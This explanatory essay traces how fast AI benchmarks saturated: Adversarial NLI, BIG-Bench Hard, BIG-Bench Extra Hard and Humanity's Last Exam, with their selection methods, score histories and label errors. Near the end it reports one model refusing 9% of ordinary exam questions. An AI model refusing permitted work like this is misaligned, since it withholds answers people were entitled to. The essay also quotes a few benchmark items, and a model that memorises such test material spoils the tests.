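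## Adversarial NLI: questions written to fool a model

SWAG and HellaSwag used wrong answers selected to fool a model, and both datasets saturated within ten weeks. *Adversarial NLI* came out five months after HellaSwag and lasted much longer, although it selected against models at least as directly. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write every item to try to fool a model that answered immediately. They wanted a benchmark that would last longer than GLUE. On the hardest part of Adversarial NLI, the best score took more than two years to rise from 48% to 75%.

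### Writing against a model

NLI stands for natural language inference. As in SNLI and MNLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither, and guessing gives 33%. Nie and colleagues collected the items like this:

1. A crowd worker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The model answers at once, and the worker sees how probable it considers each label.
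3. If the model is right, the worker tries again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the item. It counts as verified if both agree with the writer, or if one does and a third person sides with the writer.

Only verified items that had fooled the model went into the test set. In one passage, a biker hit a lamppost, and the model had to judge the statement that the lamppost was stationary. The statement follows because lampposts don't move, but the model answered that it neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it.

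Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of question writing. Between rounds, they trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, for the writers to try to fool.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the writers faced | BERT-Large | RoBERTa, also trained on Round 1 | RoBERTa, also trained on Rounds 1 and 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
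| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts that gave a verified error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Test score of the model the writers faced | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Best score at release | 73.8% (RoBERTa) | 50.7% (XLNet) | 48.3% (XLNet) |

BERT-Large scores 0% on Round 1 by construction. In the later rounds, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seed, and each attempt could go to a different copy. A statement that fooled one copy by accident would often have failed to fool another. The copies still scored well below chance, so the writers had mostly found weaknesses that all the copies shared.

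### Scores since 2019

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates the release of Adversarial NLI to October 31, 2019. Later scores come from models fine-tuned on the training items and from general models that saw at most a few worked examples.

| Date | Model | Preparation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | XLNet | fine-tuned | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | one example | – | 33.9% | – |
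| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | one example | – | 39.7% | – |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | fine-tuned | – | – | 74.7% |
| 2023 | PaLM 2-L | one example | 73.1% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| November 2024 | Largest Llama and Mistral models | a few examples | – | – | at most 70% |

The 33.9% and 39.7% figures come from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which compares that 530-billion-parameter model with GPT-3. General models therefore stayed near chance for two years and then improved quickly. Fine-tuned models followed a similar path on Round 3. *ST-MoE* (2022) gives the previous best score as 53.4%, only 5 points above the score at release. Its own 269-billion-parameter model scored another 21 points higher.

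The PaLM 2-L scores are from HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, a list of published results. It also includes T5-3B, a much smaller model that scored 81.8%, 72.5% and 74.8% on the three rounds when prompted for explanations in a 2023 paper. By the 80% rule, Round 1 therefore lasted at most about three and a half years, compared with 67 days for HellaSwag. None of these sources reports a score of 80% on Round 2 or 3.

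The 2024 figures come from *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), which tested only base models, which lack the further training that turns models into assistants. It used Round 3's development set, not its test set. Today's frontier models are far more capable and may well have passed 80%, but developers now rarely report the benchmark.

Accuracy on Round 3 rose from 48.3% to 74.7% in 27 months, which can be explained without a release effect. After a correction for guessing, and at the pace of 0.42 units a year used for SWAG and HellaSwag, the rise should take 25 months with a slope of 2. With a slope of 5 it should take only 10, so either Round 3's items vary a lot in difficulty or progress on them was unusually slow.

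### Developer interest and disputed labels

Developers paid less attention to Adversarial NLI than to HellaSwag, which may be one reason for the slow progress. Chizhov and colleagues point out that HellaSwag still appears in the reports on models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Madaan and colleagues overstate the case when they write that GPT-3 was the only big release to report a score on a task like Adversarial NLI, since the reports on Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM 2 did so too.

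RoBERTa's score jumped on HellaSwag even though its developers had not used the benchmark to design the model, which is evidence against attributing HellaSwag's fast rise to a release effect and Adversarial NLI's slow one to neglect. GPT-3 provides a cleaner comparison, because its developers had not fine-tuned it on either benchmark. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that with one worked example the model scored 78.1% on HellaSwag and no better than chance on Round 2 of Adversarial NLI. Both scores come from the same model at the same date, so the gap has to come mainly from the items. Low interest could still have slowed the later rise on Adversarial NLI, when fewer teams were trying to improve on the best score.

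Disputed labels could also hold scores down. Checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in Round 1 and 83.9% in Round 3. Agreement was similar for SNLI (85.8%) and MNLI (85.2%), yet models have passed 90% on both. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert in linguistics spent several hundred hours reviewing all 3,200 development items. The expert disagreed with the label on about 3% and found more than one reasonable label on about another 3%. If the test items are similar, the ceiling should be around 95%, about the same as HellaSwag's.

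A few people may miss disagreements that a larger group would reveal. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) discusses ChaosNLI, for which 100 people relabeled each item in a set drawn mostly from SNLI and MNLI. The majority label changed on 22% of the items, but that rate is probably much too high for a whole dataset, because ChaosNLI's builders chose SNLI and MNLI items on which the original annotators had been split. If the rate were that high on Adversarial NLI, a perfect model would score only 78%, and 75% would be close to the ceiling. Disagreement may explain some of the flattening around 75%, but it can't explain why scores stayed around 50% for so long.

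### Harder reasoning or a higher bar

Nie and colleagues expected each round to push the writers toward harder kinds of reasoning. For example, once a model had trained on items about dates and ages, writers would have to fool it some other way. The expert's tags seem to show this happening. The share of items that depend on numbers fell from 41% in Round 1 to 20% in Round 3, while the share that depend on basics such as negation or word meaning rose from 31% to 50%. The share that need outside knowledge or judgments of plausibility rose only from 58% to 64%.

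Most of the drop in numerical items, however, came when the passages came from new sources. Between Rounds 1 and 2, which both used Wikipedia, their share fell by only 2 percentage points. It halved in Round 3, which added fiction and news. Short stories open with dates less often than Wikipedia articles do.

The type of reasoning an item requires is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Williams and colleagues measured the probability that one of Round 3's RoBERTa models gave the correct label. On items that depend on numbers, this probability averaged 0.72 in Round 1 and 0.20 in Round 3. The model had trained on Round 1's training items, and the writers had chosen Round 3's items because it or a near copy got them wrong. So writers could find plenty of items that the model failed within a single category.

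A better explanation is that the later rounds were further beyond what models could do. Nie and colleagues trained and tested a version of RoBERTa on the statements alone, without the passages needed to do the real task.

| RoBERTa's input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Passage and statement | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Reading the passage added less than 3 points to RoBERTa's score on Rounds 2 and 3, so nearly everything it scored above chance could have come from writing habits, such as using negation in contradictions. The starting scores of around 50% therefore make the later rounds look much closer to the frontier than they were. Targeting didn't help much either. Adding a round's training items raised RoBERTa's score on that round by about 25 points, roughly what HellaSwag's training set had added, but a model that never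 saw the passages did almost as well.

Round 1 behaved more like HellaSwag. Its writers also tried to fool BERT-Large, and RoBERTa was out by the time Nie and colleagues published. With both models trained on all three rounds, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on Round 1 and by less than 1 point on each of the other two. If Round 1 had been released by itself in May 2019, when HellaSwag came out, its top score would have jumped by 16 points with RoBERTa's release that July. After correcting for guessing, the logit of the Round 1 score rose by 1.0 from BERT to RoBERTa, compared with 0.72 on RACE, which was not filtered against BERT, and 1.99 on HellaSwag.

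The difference between the rounds shows that selecting questions a model gets wrong doesn't guarantee fast saturation. Scores rose quickly on Round 1 because a clearly better model already existed. For Rounds 2 and 3, the writers faced the best kind of model available, and other models from around the same time couldn't answer the questions either. Writers who stop as soon as a model fails can't tell whether models will learn to answer the question soon or only after years.

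### The filter model's disadvantage

RoBERTa was also at a particular disadvantage on Rounds 2 and 3, which were written to fool it. It beat XLNet, another model from the same year, by 6 points on Round 1 but trailed it by 2 points on Round 2 and 4 on Round 3. Training on more items of the same kind did not remove the disadvantage. If RoBERTa would otherwise have kept its 6-point lead, being the model the questions were written to fool lowered its score by 8 to 10 points.

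Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On Round 1, about half of their 18 models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On Rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. They caution that the question writers had tried to fool only two of these models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, which is too few to measure the effect reliably.

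XLNet's results suggest that a new model without RoBERTa's disadvantage could raise scores by a few points at once, but that most of the difficulty would remain. The question writers had not tried to fool XLNet, yet it beat BERT by only 2 points on Round 2 and 5 on Round 3, compared with 10 on Round 1.

### Dynabench and the moving target

Nie and colleagues planned to collect another round of items if models solved the existing ones quickly. Facebook AI's *Introducing a new large scale dynamic data set* argues that benchmarks in general should stop being static targets. Several of the same researchers later helped build Dynabench, a platform Facebook AI launched in September 2020, where people can write new items against current models indefinitely.

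Time to saturation is hard to define for such a test. Each new round replaces the items with ones that the latest model failed, so that model's score drops again however much it has improved. Timing each round separately only partly helps, because the builders decide when the next one starts and may replace a round before any model has solved it or long after.

Another way to measure saturation is by the writers' success rate. On Wikipedia passages, the share of attempts that produced a verified error fell from 18.3% in Round 1 to 8.1% in Round 2 and 6.9% in Round 3, while the median number of tries rose from two to four and then five. A test could count as saturated when writers can no longer fool the model within ten tries. But as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, the error rate tracks model quality only if the writers and the difficulty of the passages stay the same, so better writers or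 better pay could make a saturated test look unsaturated.

A moving test would also make a release effect harder to detect. Suppose publishing one round leads developers to fix the weaknesses it exposed. The writers in the next round would look for other weaknesses, so the starting score could be as low as before. Researchers would have to keep testing new models on the old rounds to see the improvement.

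## BIG-Bench Hard: tasks kept because models had failed them

Suzgun, Scales and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard, released in October 2022, by selecting whole tasks rather than individual items or wrong answers, as had been done for SWAG, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI. They used 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. In the same paper, they prompted existing models to write out their reasoning before answering, and the best model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23.

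### From 204 tasks to 23

The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They range from physics problems and logic puzzles to tests for social bias. BIG-Bench as a whole was already hard, and the best models in 2022 averaged less than 20 on a scale where 100 means very good performance, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024).

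Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the criteria for leaving a task out:

1. It has more than three subtasks.
2. It has fewer than 103 examples, too few for three worked examples and 100 test questions.
3. It has no scores from human raters.
4. It uses a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match.
5. The best reported model beats the average human rater on it.

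Only the last criterion depends on how models did. The others are practical, so some of the 181 discarded tasks may have been just as hard for models as the 23 that remained.

The last criterion also compares models with people rather than with a fixed score. A task would stay if raters averaged 95% and the best model 90%, or if raters averaged 40% and the best model 35%. BIG-Bench Hard could therefore contain tasks of very different difficulty, including some on which models already did quite well.

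Chance matters much less in selecting whole tasks than in filtering single items. BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions, or about 280 per task. If a model answers half of a task's questions correctly, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. A few tasks close to the human average may have stayed in by chance, but a second run of the same models with the same prompts would have selected nearly the same tasks.

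### The same models, asked differently

The earlier results came from models that had to answer directly. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, for example, the model had to evaluate the logical expression "not ( ( not not True ) )" and immediately reply "True" or "False". In step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting, the model first sees a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, then writes its own steps before answering. For this expression, it could write that "not not True" is True, so the whole expression is False.

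Suzgun and colleagues wrote three such examples by hand for each of the 23 tasks. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) reports that, with these examples, Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 tasks and OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code, beat it on 17.

PaLM's 10 tasks are clearer evidence that the prompt caused the improvement. PaLM was one of the models whose direct answers had fallen short of the human average, so on those tasks the same model failed and then succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues don't list Codex among those earlier models, so its 17 tasks may reflect a better model as well as a better prompt. But when they ran Codex on all 23 tasks, it did better on average with step-by-step prompting than with direct answers, and their scores closely matched the published ones on every task but one.

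Codex improved mainly on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. It gained little on tasks about ordinary language and got worse on some of them. We would expect this if the direct format had been the obstacle, because algorithmic questions often have several steps and a direct answer leaves no room to work through them.

The worked examples might instead have taught the models how to do the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rewriting the examples so that the reasoning was wrong but the final answer was right. Codex did almost as well with the faulty examples as with sound ones, which means much of its improvement cannot have come from learning a correct method. Schaeffer and colleagues also found logical errors in the original examples for at least three tasks, and Suzgun and colleagues confirmed these errors.

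Even changing the instruction can greatly affect a model's score. In the object-counting task, a typical question is how many fruits there are in a list of an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) compared the default human-written instruction for this task with one found by an automatic search. The same InstructGPT model scored 2 with the first and 44 with the second on a normalized scale, so the lower score greatly understated its ability to count.

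### Gains from before the release

PaLM, whose paper appeared in April 2022, and Codex both existed before BIG-Bench Hard came out that October, so its release cannot have caused the gains that Suzgun and colleagues reported for them. It also cannot have inspired chain-of-thought prompting, which a paper had introduced in January.

Researchers had already seen gains this large elsewhere. *Text and Patterns* (September 2022) reports that PaLM solved 9.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K when it answered directly and 57.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Codex rose from 20.8% to 60.8%. The same study tried written-out reasoning on questions about dates and sports, the subjects of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Someone who knew these results could have guessed in September that many of the 23 tasks would soon look easier.

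BIG-Bench might still have had a release effect, since its tasks were public before BIG-Bench Hard existed and may have encouraged work on reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues also wrote their examples specifically for the 23 tasks. This is a mild form of targeting, but it came before publication, and the results with faulty examples make it less important.

PaLM's training was over before BIG-Bench Hard existed, so it had not adapted to the benchmark when it passed the human average on 10 of its tasks. The usual account leaves out this order of events. The newsletter Turing Post calls the benchmark essentially obsolete and blames a cycle in which researchers devise a new test and "models quickly adapt", with laboratories tuning their models to the format. That may explain some of the later gains.

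### A starting score belongs to a model and a prompt

BIG-Bench Hard kept the tasks that a group of models failed when answering directly, so it was likely to keep tasks that need intermediate steps. Changing the prompt then had much the same effect as replacing BERT-Large with RoBERTa had on HellaSwag.

A model may score poorly on a task because it lacks the ability or because the prompt keeps it from using an ability it has. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) offers a rule for telling these apart and applies it to six BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. An ability counts as absent only if the model stays within 5 points of chance under every condition tried, including answering directly, reasoning step by step, and having the algorithm written out in the prompt. If the model beats that threshold only when it reasons step by step, the ability is present but a direct answer doesn't reveal it.

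The rule can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may find a better prompt later. On the tasks where PaLM stayed below the human average even with reasoning, we don't know whether the model or the prompt was at fault. On the 10 it passed, the earlier failures were clearly due to the prompt. Its earlier scores on those tasks accurately measured how well PaLM answered directly, but they were far below the best it could do.

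For the release effect, the better starting score is the highest that any existing model can reach with any known method. By that standard, BIG-Bench Hard's starting score was the one Codex got with step-by-step prompting. The lower scores used to select the tasks were already out of date when the benchmark was released.

Measuring direct answers has since become harder, because many newer models reason even when not asked to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models for only the final answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, 32% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens (a few words), and about 44% of those contained a step of reasoning.

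Ariel and colleagues then forced a direct answer by writing the start of the reply and cutting the model off after 16 tokens. Step-by-step prompting raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 8 points over the answers it gave when asked for a direct answer, and by 16 points over the forced answers. Two benchmark builders could therefore report starting scores for "direct answers" that differ by 8 points on the same model and questions. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

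### From the human average to 90%

Models had beaten the average rater on BIG-Bench Hard by October 2022, but their scores were still well short of saturation. Part of the later rise came from new prompting methods. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a model write its reasoning as a computer program. A Python interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model works out the rest, such as whether a plum is a fruit. This method scored 84% with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022, which was 12 points more than step-by-step prompting. With GPT-4 it scored 91%.

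BIG-Bench Hard had thus saturated by December 2023, within 14 months, under the 80% rule in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. The model that reached this level was almost as old as the benchmark. Better prompting raised the score from 72% to 84%. At the pace of 0.42 units a year used for the earlier datasets, and ignoring guessing, the same gain from ordinary progress would take four months with a slope of 5 and ten months with a slope of 2.

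The release of BIG-Bench Hard may have contributed to these 12 points. Li and colleagues had the benchmark available while developing their method, and they chose it partly because it came with human scores and ready-made prompts. Some of the improvement also comes from the Python interpreter, which does multi-step arithmetic almost perfectly, so the score on that task no longer measures whether the model can calculate.

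Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest score, 93.1%, in LLM Stats' list of published results, *BIG-Bench Hard*. However, one 2026 study still classes the benchmark as unsaturated.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Its builders kept revising each task until two reference models from Google's Gemini family both scored below 70% on it, rather than deleting the questions that models solved. The new tasks include following objects and events through long texts and learning unfamiliar rules from examples. All but one have 200 questions, according to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid* (2026).

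The 70% limit is loose. A task could stay whether a reference model scored 65% or 5% on it. Task difficulty should therefore vary widely, giving the benchmark a shallow slope and making it take longer to saturate. The limit also applied to finished models with reasoning available, which avoided BIG-Bench Hard's problem of selecting tasks with a prompt that was already out of date.

The starting scores depend heavily on the averaging method. The paper's main measure is the harmonic mean of the task scores, which is pulled down sharply by low scores. For example, a model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. By this measure, the best general-purpose model started at 9.8% and the best model specialized in reasoning at 44.8%. On a plain average over all questions, the best scores for the two types of model were 23.9% and 54.2%.

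Later results mostly use the plain average:

| Model | Reasons before answering | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model at release, February 2025 | no | 23.9% |
| Best reasoning model at release, February 2025 | yes | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | yes | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | yes | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 74.4% |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports the Gemma scores as a comparison of two generations of open models. The score rose by 55 points from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, marks the Gemma 3 result as "no think", so the comparison changes both the model and the way it answers. Reasoning models had already reached 54.2% when the benchmark came out, so the first 35 of the 55 points only matched what those models had scored.

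LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* makes progress look even faster. It introduces the benchmark with the harmonic means of 9.8% and 44.8%, then ranks models by their plain averages, with Gemma 4 31B first at 74.4%. A reader who takes 44.8% as the earlier record sees a gain of 30 points, but the gain in plain averages is 20 points.

Some low scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard also have little to do with ability. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid*, the open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.1%, but the scoring program could not extract an answer from 58.3% of its replies. Of the remaining replies, 46% were correct. Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same, 20.3%, with hardly any failed extractions. GPT-OSS probably finished easier questions more often, so its true level may be well below 46%, but a successor could still gain many points just by finishing its answers properly.

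The rise to 74.4% shows no sign of a release effect. A ranking on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page is dated April 2, 2026, so the model was out by then, about 13 months after the benchmark. At the usual 0.55 units a year, going from 54.2% to 74.4% should take four months with a slope of 5 and ten months with a slope of 2. Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise either, because Gemma 4's pretraining data ends in January 2025, a month before the benchmark appeared.

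So no published score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard has reached 80%, but few of the best models have published scores. LLM Stats lists only nine models, all with scores reported by their own developers. The highest-scoring of these, Gemma 4 31B, placed only 43rd in a human-voted chatbot ranking from June 2026 that Google DeepMind cites. Today's frontier models are considerably stronger, and some would probably score above 80%.

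## Humanity's Last Exam: questions screened against leading models

Unlike BIG-Bench Hard, which was selected from existing tasks, Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) consists of new questions written by experts to defeat leading models. Each question was tested on those models before it was accepted. The best of the models used for this screening scored 8.0% on the finished exam. Less than fifteen months later, a newer model scored 56.8% without tools.

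### How a question got into the exam

The Center for AI Safety organized the exam with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that frontier models had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test, and that the new exam was meant to be the last of its kind. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, supplied questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the other subjects range from chemistry to classical ballet. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer.

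The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. A question went through four steps:

1. The contributor enters the question with its answer and a written solution.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 try to answer it. If it has no image, o1-mini and o1-preview try it too. A question with an exact answer passes only if every model gets it wrong. A multiple-choice question can pass with one model getting it right, since that may be a lucky guess.
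3. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees comment on the question, and the contributor revises it.
4. The organizers and trained expert reviewers pick the questions for the exam.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screening. The first review left 6,000 candidates, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. The public exam now has 2,500 questions, and the organizers keep another set private.

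The number of public questions has changed. An early version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports 3,000, while the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 2,700 before the organizers finalized the exam in April 2025. They removed errors that users had reported and questions that were easy to look up, and replaced some of them. They counted a question as easy to look up if a model answered it correctly with web search but wrongly without it. This was a second round of selection for difficulty, against models with search, so it also lowered the starting point for scores with tools.

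The procedure deletes questions that models solve, but it also resembles Adversarial NLI, because contributors could revise a question and try again. The organizers encouraged contributors to revise a question, for example by adding answer options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The 70,000 attempts therefore probably include many versions of the same questions.

The screening must have lowered the starting score considerably. It rejected about 57,000 attempted questions, or 81%, because at least one of the six models answered correctly. Even if no two models had solved the same question, the best one would have solved at least about 14% of all attempted questions. Models tend to solve the same easy questions, so its actual share was probably much higher. Reviewers might have rejected many of the easy questions anyway, but an unscreened exam by the same experts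 would almost certainly have started well above 8%.

### Scores at release

The models would have scored close to zero on the finished exam if they had repeated their screening answers, but they did slightly better. Two of the models Phan and colleagues tested cannot process images, so the table compares scores on the text-only questions.

| Model | Used in the screening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
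| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | no | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues attribute the low but non-zero scores to chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, so it sometimes solves a question that it failed in the screening. It may also have been unlucky with its multiple-choice guesses during the screening. The organizers chose to leave in the questions that models solved on a second try.

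The multiple-choice rule probably contributed too. If exactly one of the six models had answered each multiple-choice question correctly, those questions would have added 4 points to the average model's score. Contributors also revised questions after the screening, which may have made some of them clearer. The organizers also switched the automatic grader from GPT-4o to o3-mini.

In the earlier hypothetical example of regression to the mean, a model solved 18% of the questions it had just failed. Here the screening models solved at most 8%. Four to six models had to fail each question, which removes much of the luck, as repeated runs of one model would.

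Scores this low are hard to interpret. Picking multiple-choice answers at random would earn up to 4.8% on the whole exam, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The models used in the screening don't seem to have been at much of a disadvantage. Grok 2 beat GPT-4o by less than a point, and DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. On Adversarial NLI, by contrast, RoBERTa scored 8 to 10 points lower because it was the model that writers tried to fool. The difference may arise because a question that is hard for only one model gets screened out if the other models can answer it. But a disadvantage would also be hard to detect when every score is near zero.

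o3-mini is the exception, with a lead of 5.6 points over o1. Most of that lead comes from two subjects. o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and 15.3% in physics, compared with 7.4% and 6.9% for o1. In computer science the two models tied, and in chemistry and the humanities o1 did better. If the screening had held o1 back in general, o3-mini should have led in nearly every subject, so its lead more likely reflects real strength in mathematical reasoning.

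### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The exam's scores over time come from different testers. For 2025, the *Nature* version gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) shows the leading score on April 1. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured Gemini 3 Pro over five runs in *HLE-Verified*. For 2026, an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Humanity's Last Exam* section of Anthropic's model card reports Claude Mythos Preview's score, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an independent test of Claude Fable 5. The table leaves out scores achieved with tools such as web search.

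| Date | Model | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% (text only) |
| April 2025 | leader on Scale AI's text-only list | 18.6% (text only) |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% (text only) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% |
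| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% |
| December 2026 | leader on Scale's official list | 54.8% |

The exam has not saturated under the 80% rule after almost two years, although its scores rose very quickly for the first fifteen months. Scores appear to have stalled since April 2026, perhaps partly because of which models the testers have run. Refusals also lower some scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. Artificial Analysis got 55.5% by using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when Fable 5 refused.

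Tools raise scores further. Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, 8 points more than without tools. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently found it on such a site. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists other scores with tools, including 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 64.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

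A history that mixes the two kinds of score can be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, scored 54.7% with tools. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists its score as 46.9% without specifying whether it had tools, and it scored 36.2% in Scale's own test. These scores span 18.5 points, though some of the difference may come from settings such as how long the model could reason before answering.

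### Models trained before and after the release

o3-mini came out in the same month as the exam, so OpenAI must have trained it beforehand. The release therefore cannot have caused the step from 8.0% to 13.4%.

The top score on the text-only list reached 18.6% a little over two months after the release. Developing a frontier model usually takes longer than that, so the developer had probably finished most of the training by January. It could still have used the exam late in development, for instance to choose between versions. The same applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first version Google released in March, although the exam could have influenced later updates.

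OpenAI had about half a year to work with the public questions before it released GPT-5, and Google had about ten months before Gemini 3 Pro. The biggest step in the table, 15 points, is between these two models, and the dates don't rule out a release effect or targeting. But access to the questions didn't always lead to high scores. Claude 4 Sonnet came out four months after the exam and scored 7.8%, no better than o1. Anthropic may not have paid much attention to the exam at that point.

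Scores could have risen this fast even if the exam's release did not speed up progress. At the usual pace of 0.55 units a year, the rise from o1's 8.0% to 56.8% should take 12 months with a slope of 5 and 30 months with a slope of 2. It took between 14 and 15 months, which fits a slope of about 4. A slope of 2 would fit just as well if the release had doubled the pace of progress. Running older models on the exam would not show which slope is right, because their scores are all too close to zero.

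Phan and colleagues, who organized the exam, wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. With a starting score of 8.0%, a slope of 5 and no release effect, the formula also predicts 50% after 11 months. Without tools, models took a few months longer to reach that score. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2025, was about 10 points short, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 50% in April 2026.

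With tools, models came closer to meeting the forecast. AI Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% on February 5, 2026. The listing doesn't mention tools, but the model probably used them, since Zhai and colleagues measured it at 39.0% on the text-only questions. The site There's An AI For That lists Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% as early as July 2025, also without making clear whether it used tools. The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, no longer includes the forecast.

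### Wrong answers that pass the screening

Filtering left MNLI with a high share of disputed labels, and the exam's screening has the same weakness. If the contributor's answer is wrong and the models all give the right one, every model is marked wrong and the question passes the screening.

Zhai and colleagues describe one such case, a question about speculative decoding. This technique speeds up language models by having a draft model propose text and a target model accept or reject each piece. The question asks what share of proposals the target accepts, on average, if the same model plays both roles. The official answer was less than 1, because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations. In theory the two roles assign identical probabilities, so the answer is exactly 1, and a model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong.

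Reviewers couldn't reliably catch such mistakes. The organizers did not expect them to check a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and many questions draw on highly specialized knowledge. After release, the organizers offered rewards for finding errors and hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

Several groups have since estimated how many errors remain:

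| Source | Questions examined | Share with a disputed or faulty answer or question |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | sample of 200 | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | about 18% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | text-only questions | about 26% |

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed physics problems for their study of AI oversight, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They closely reviewed 99 text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

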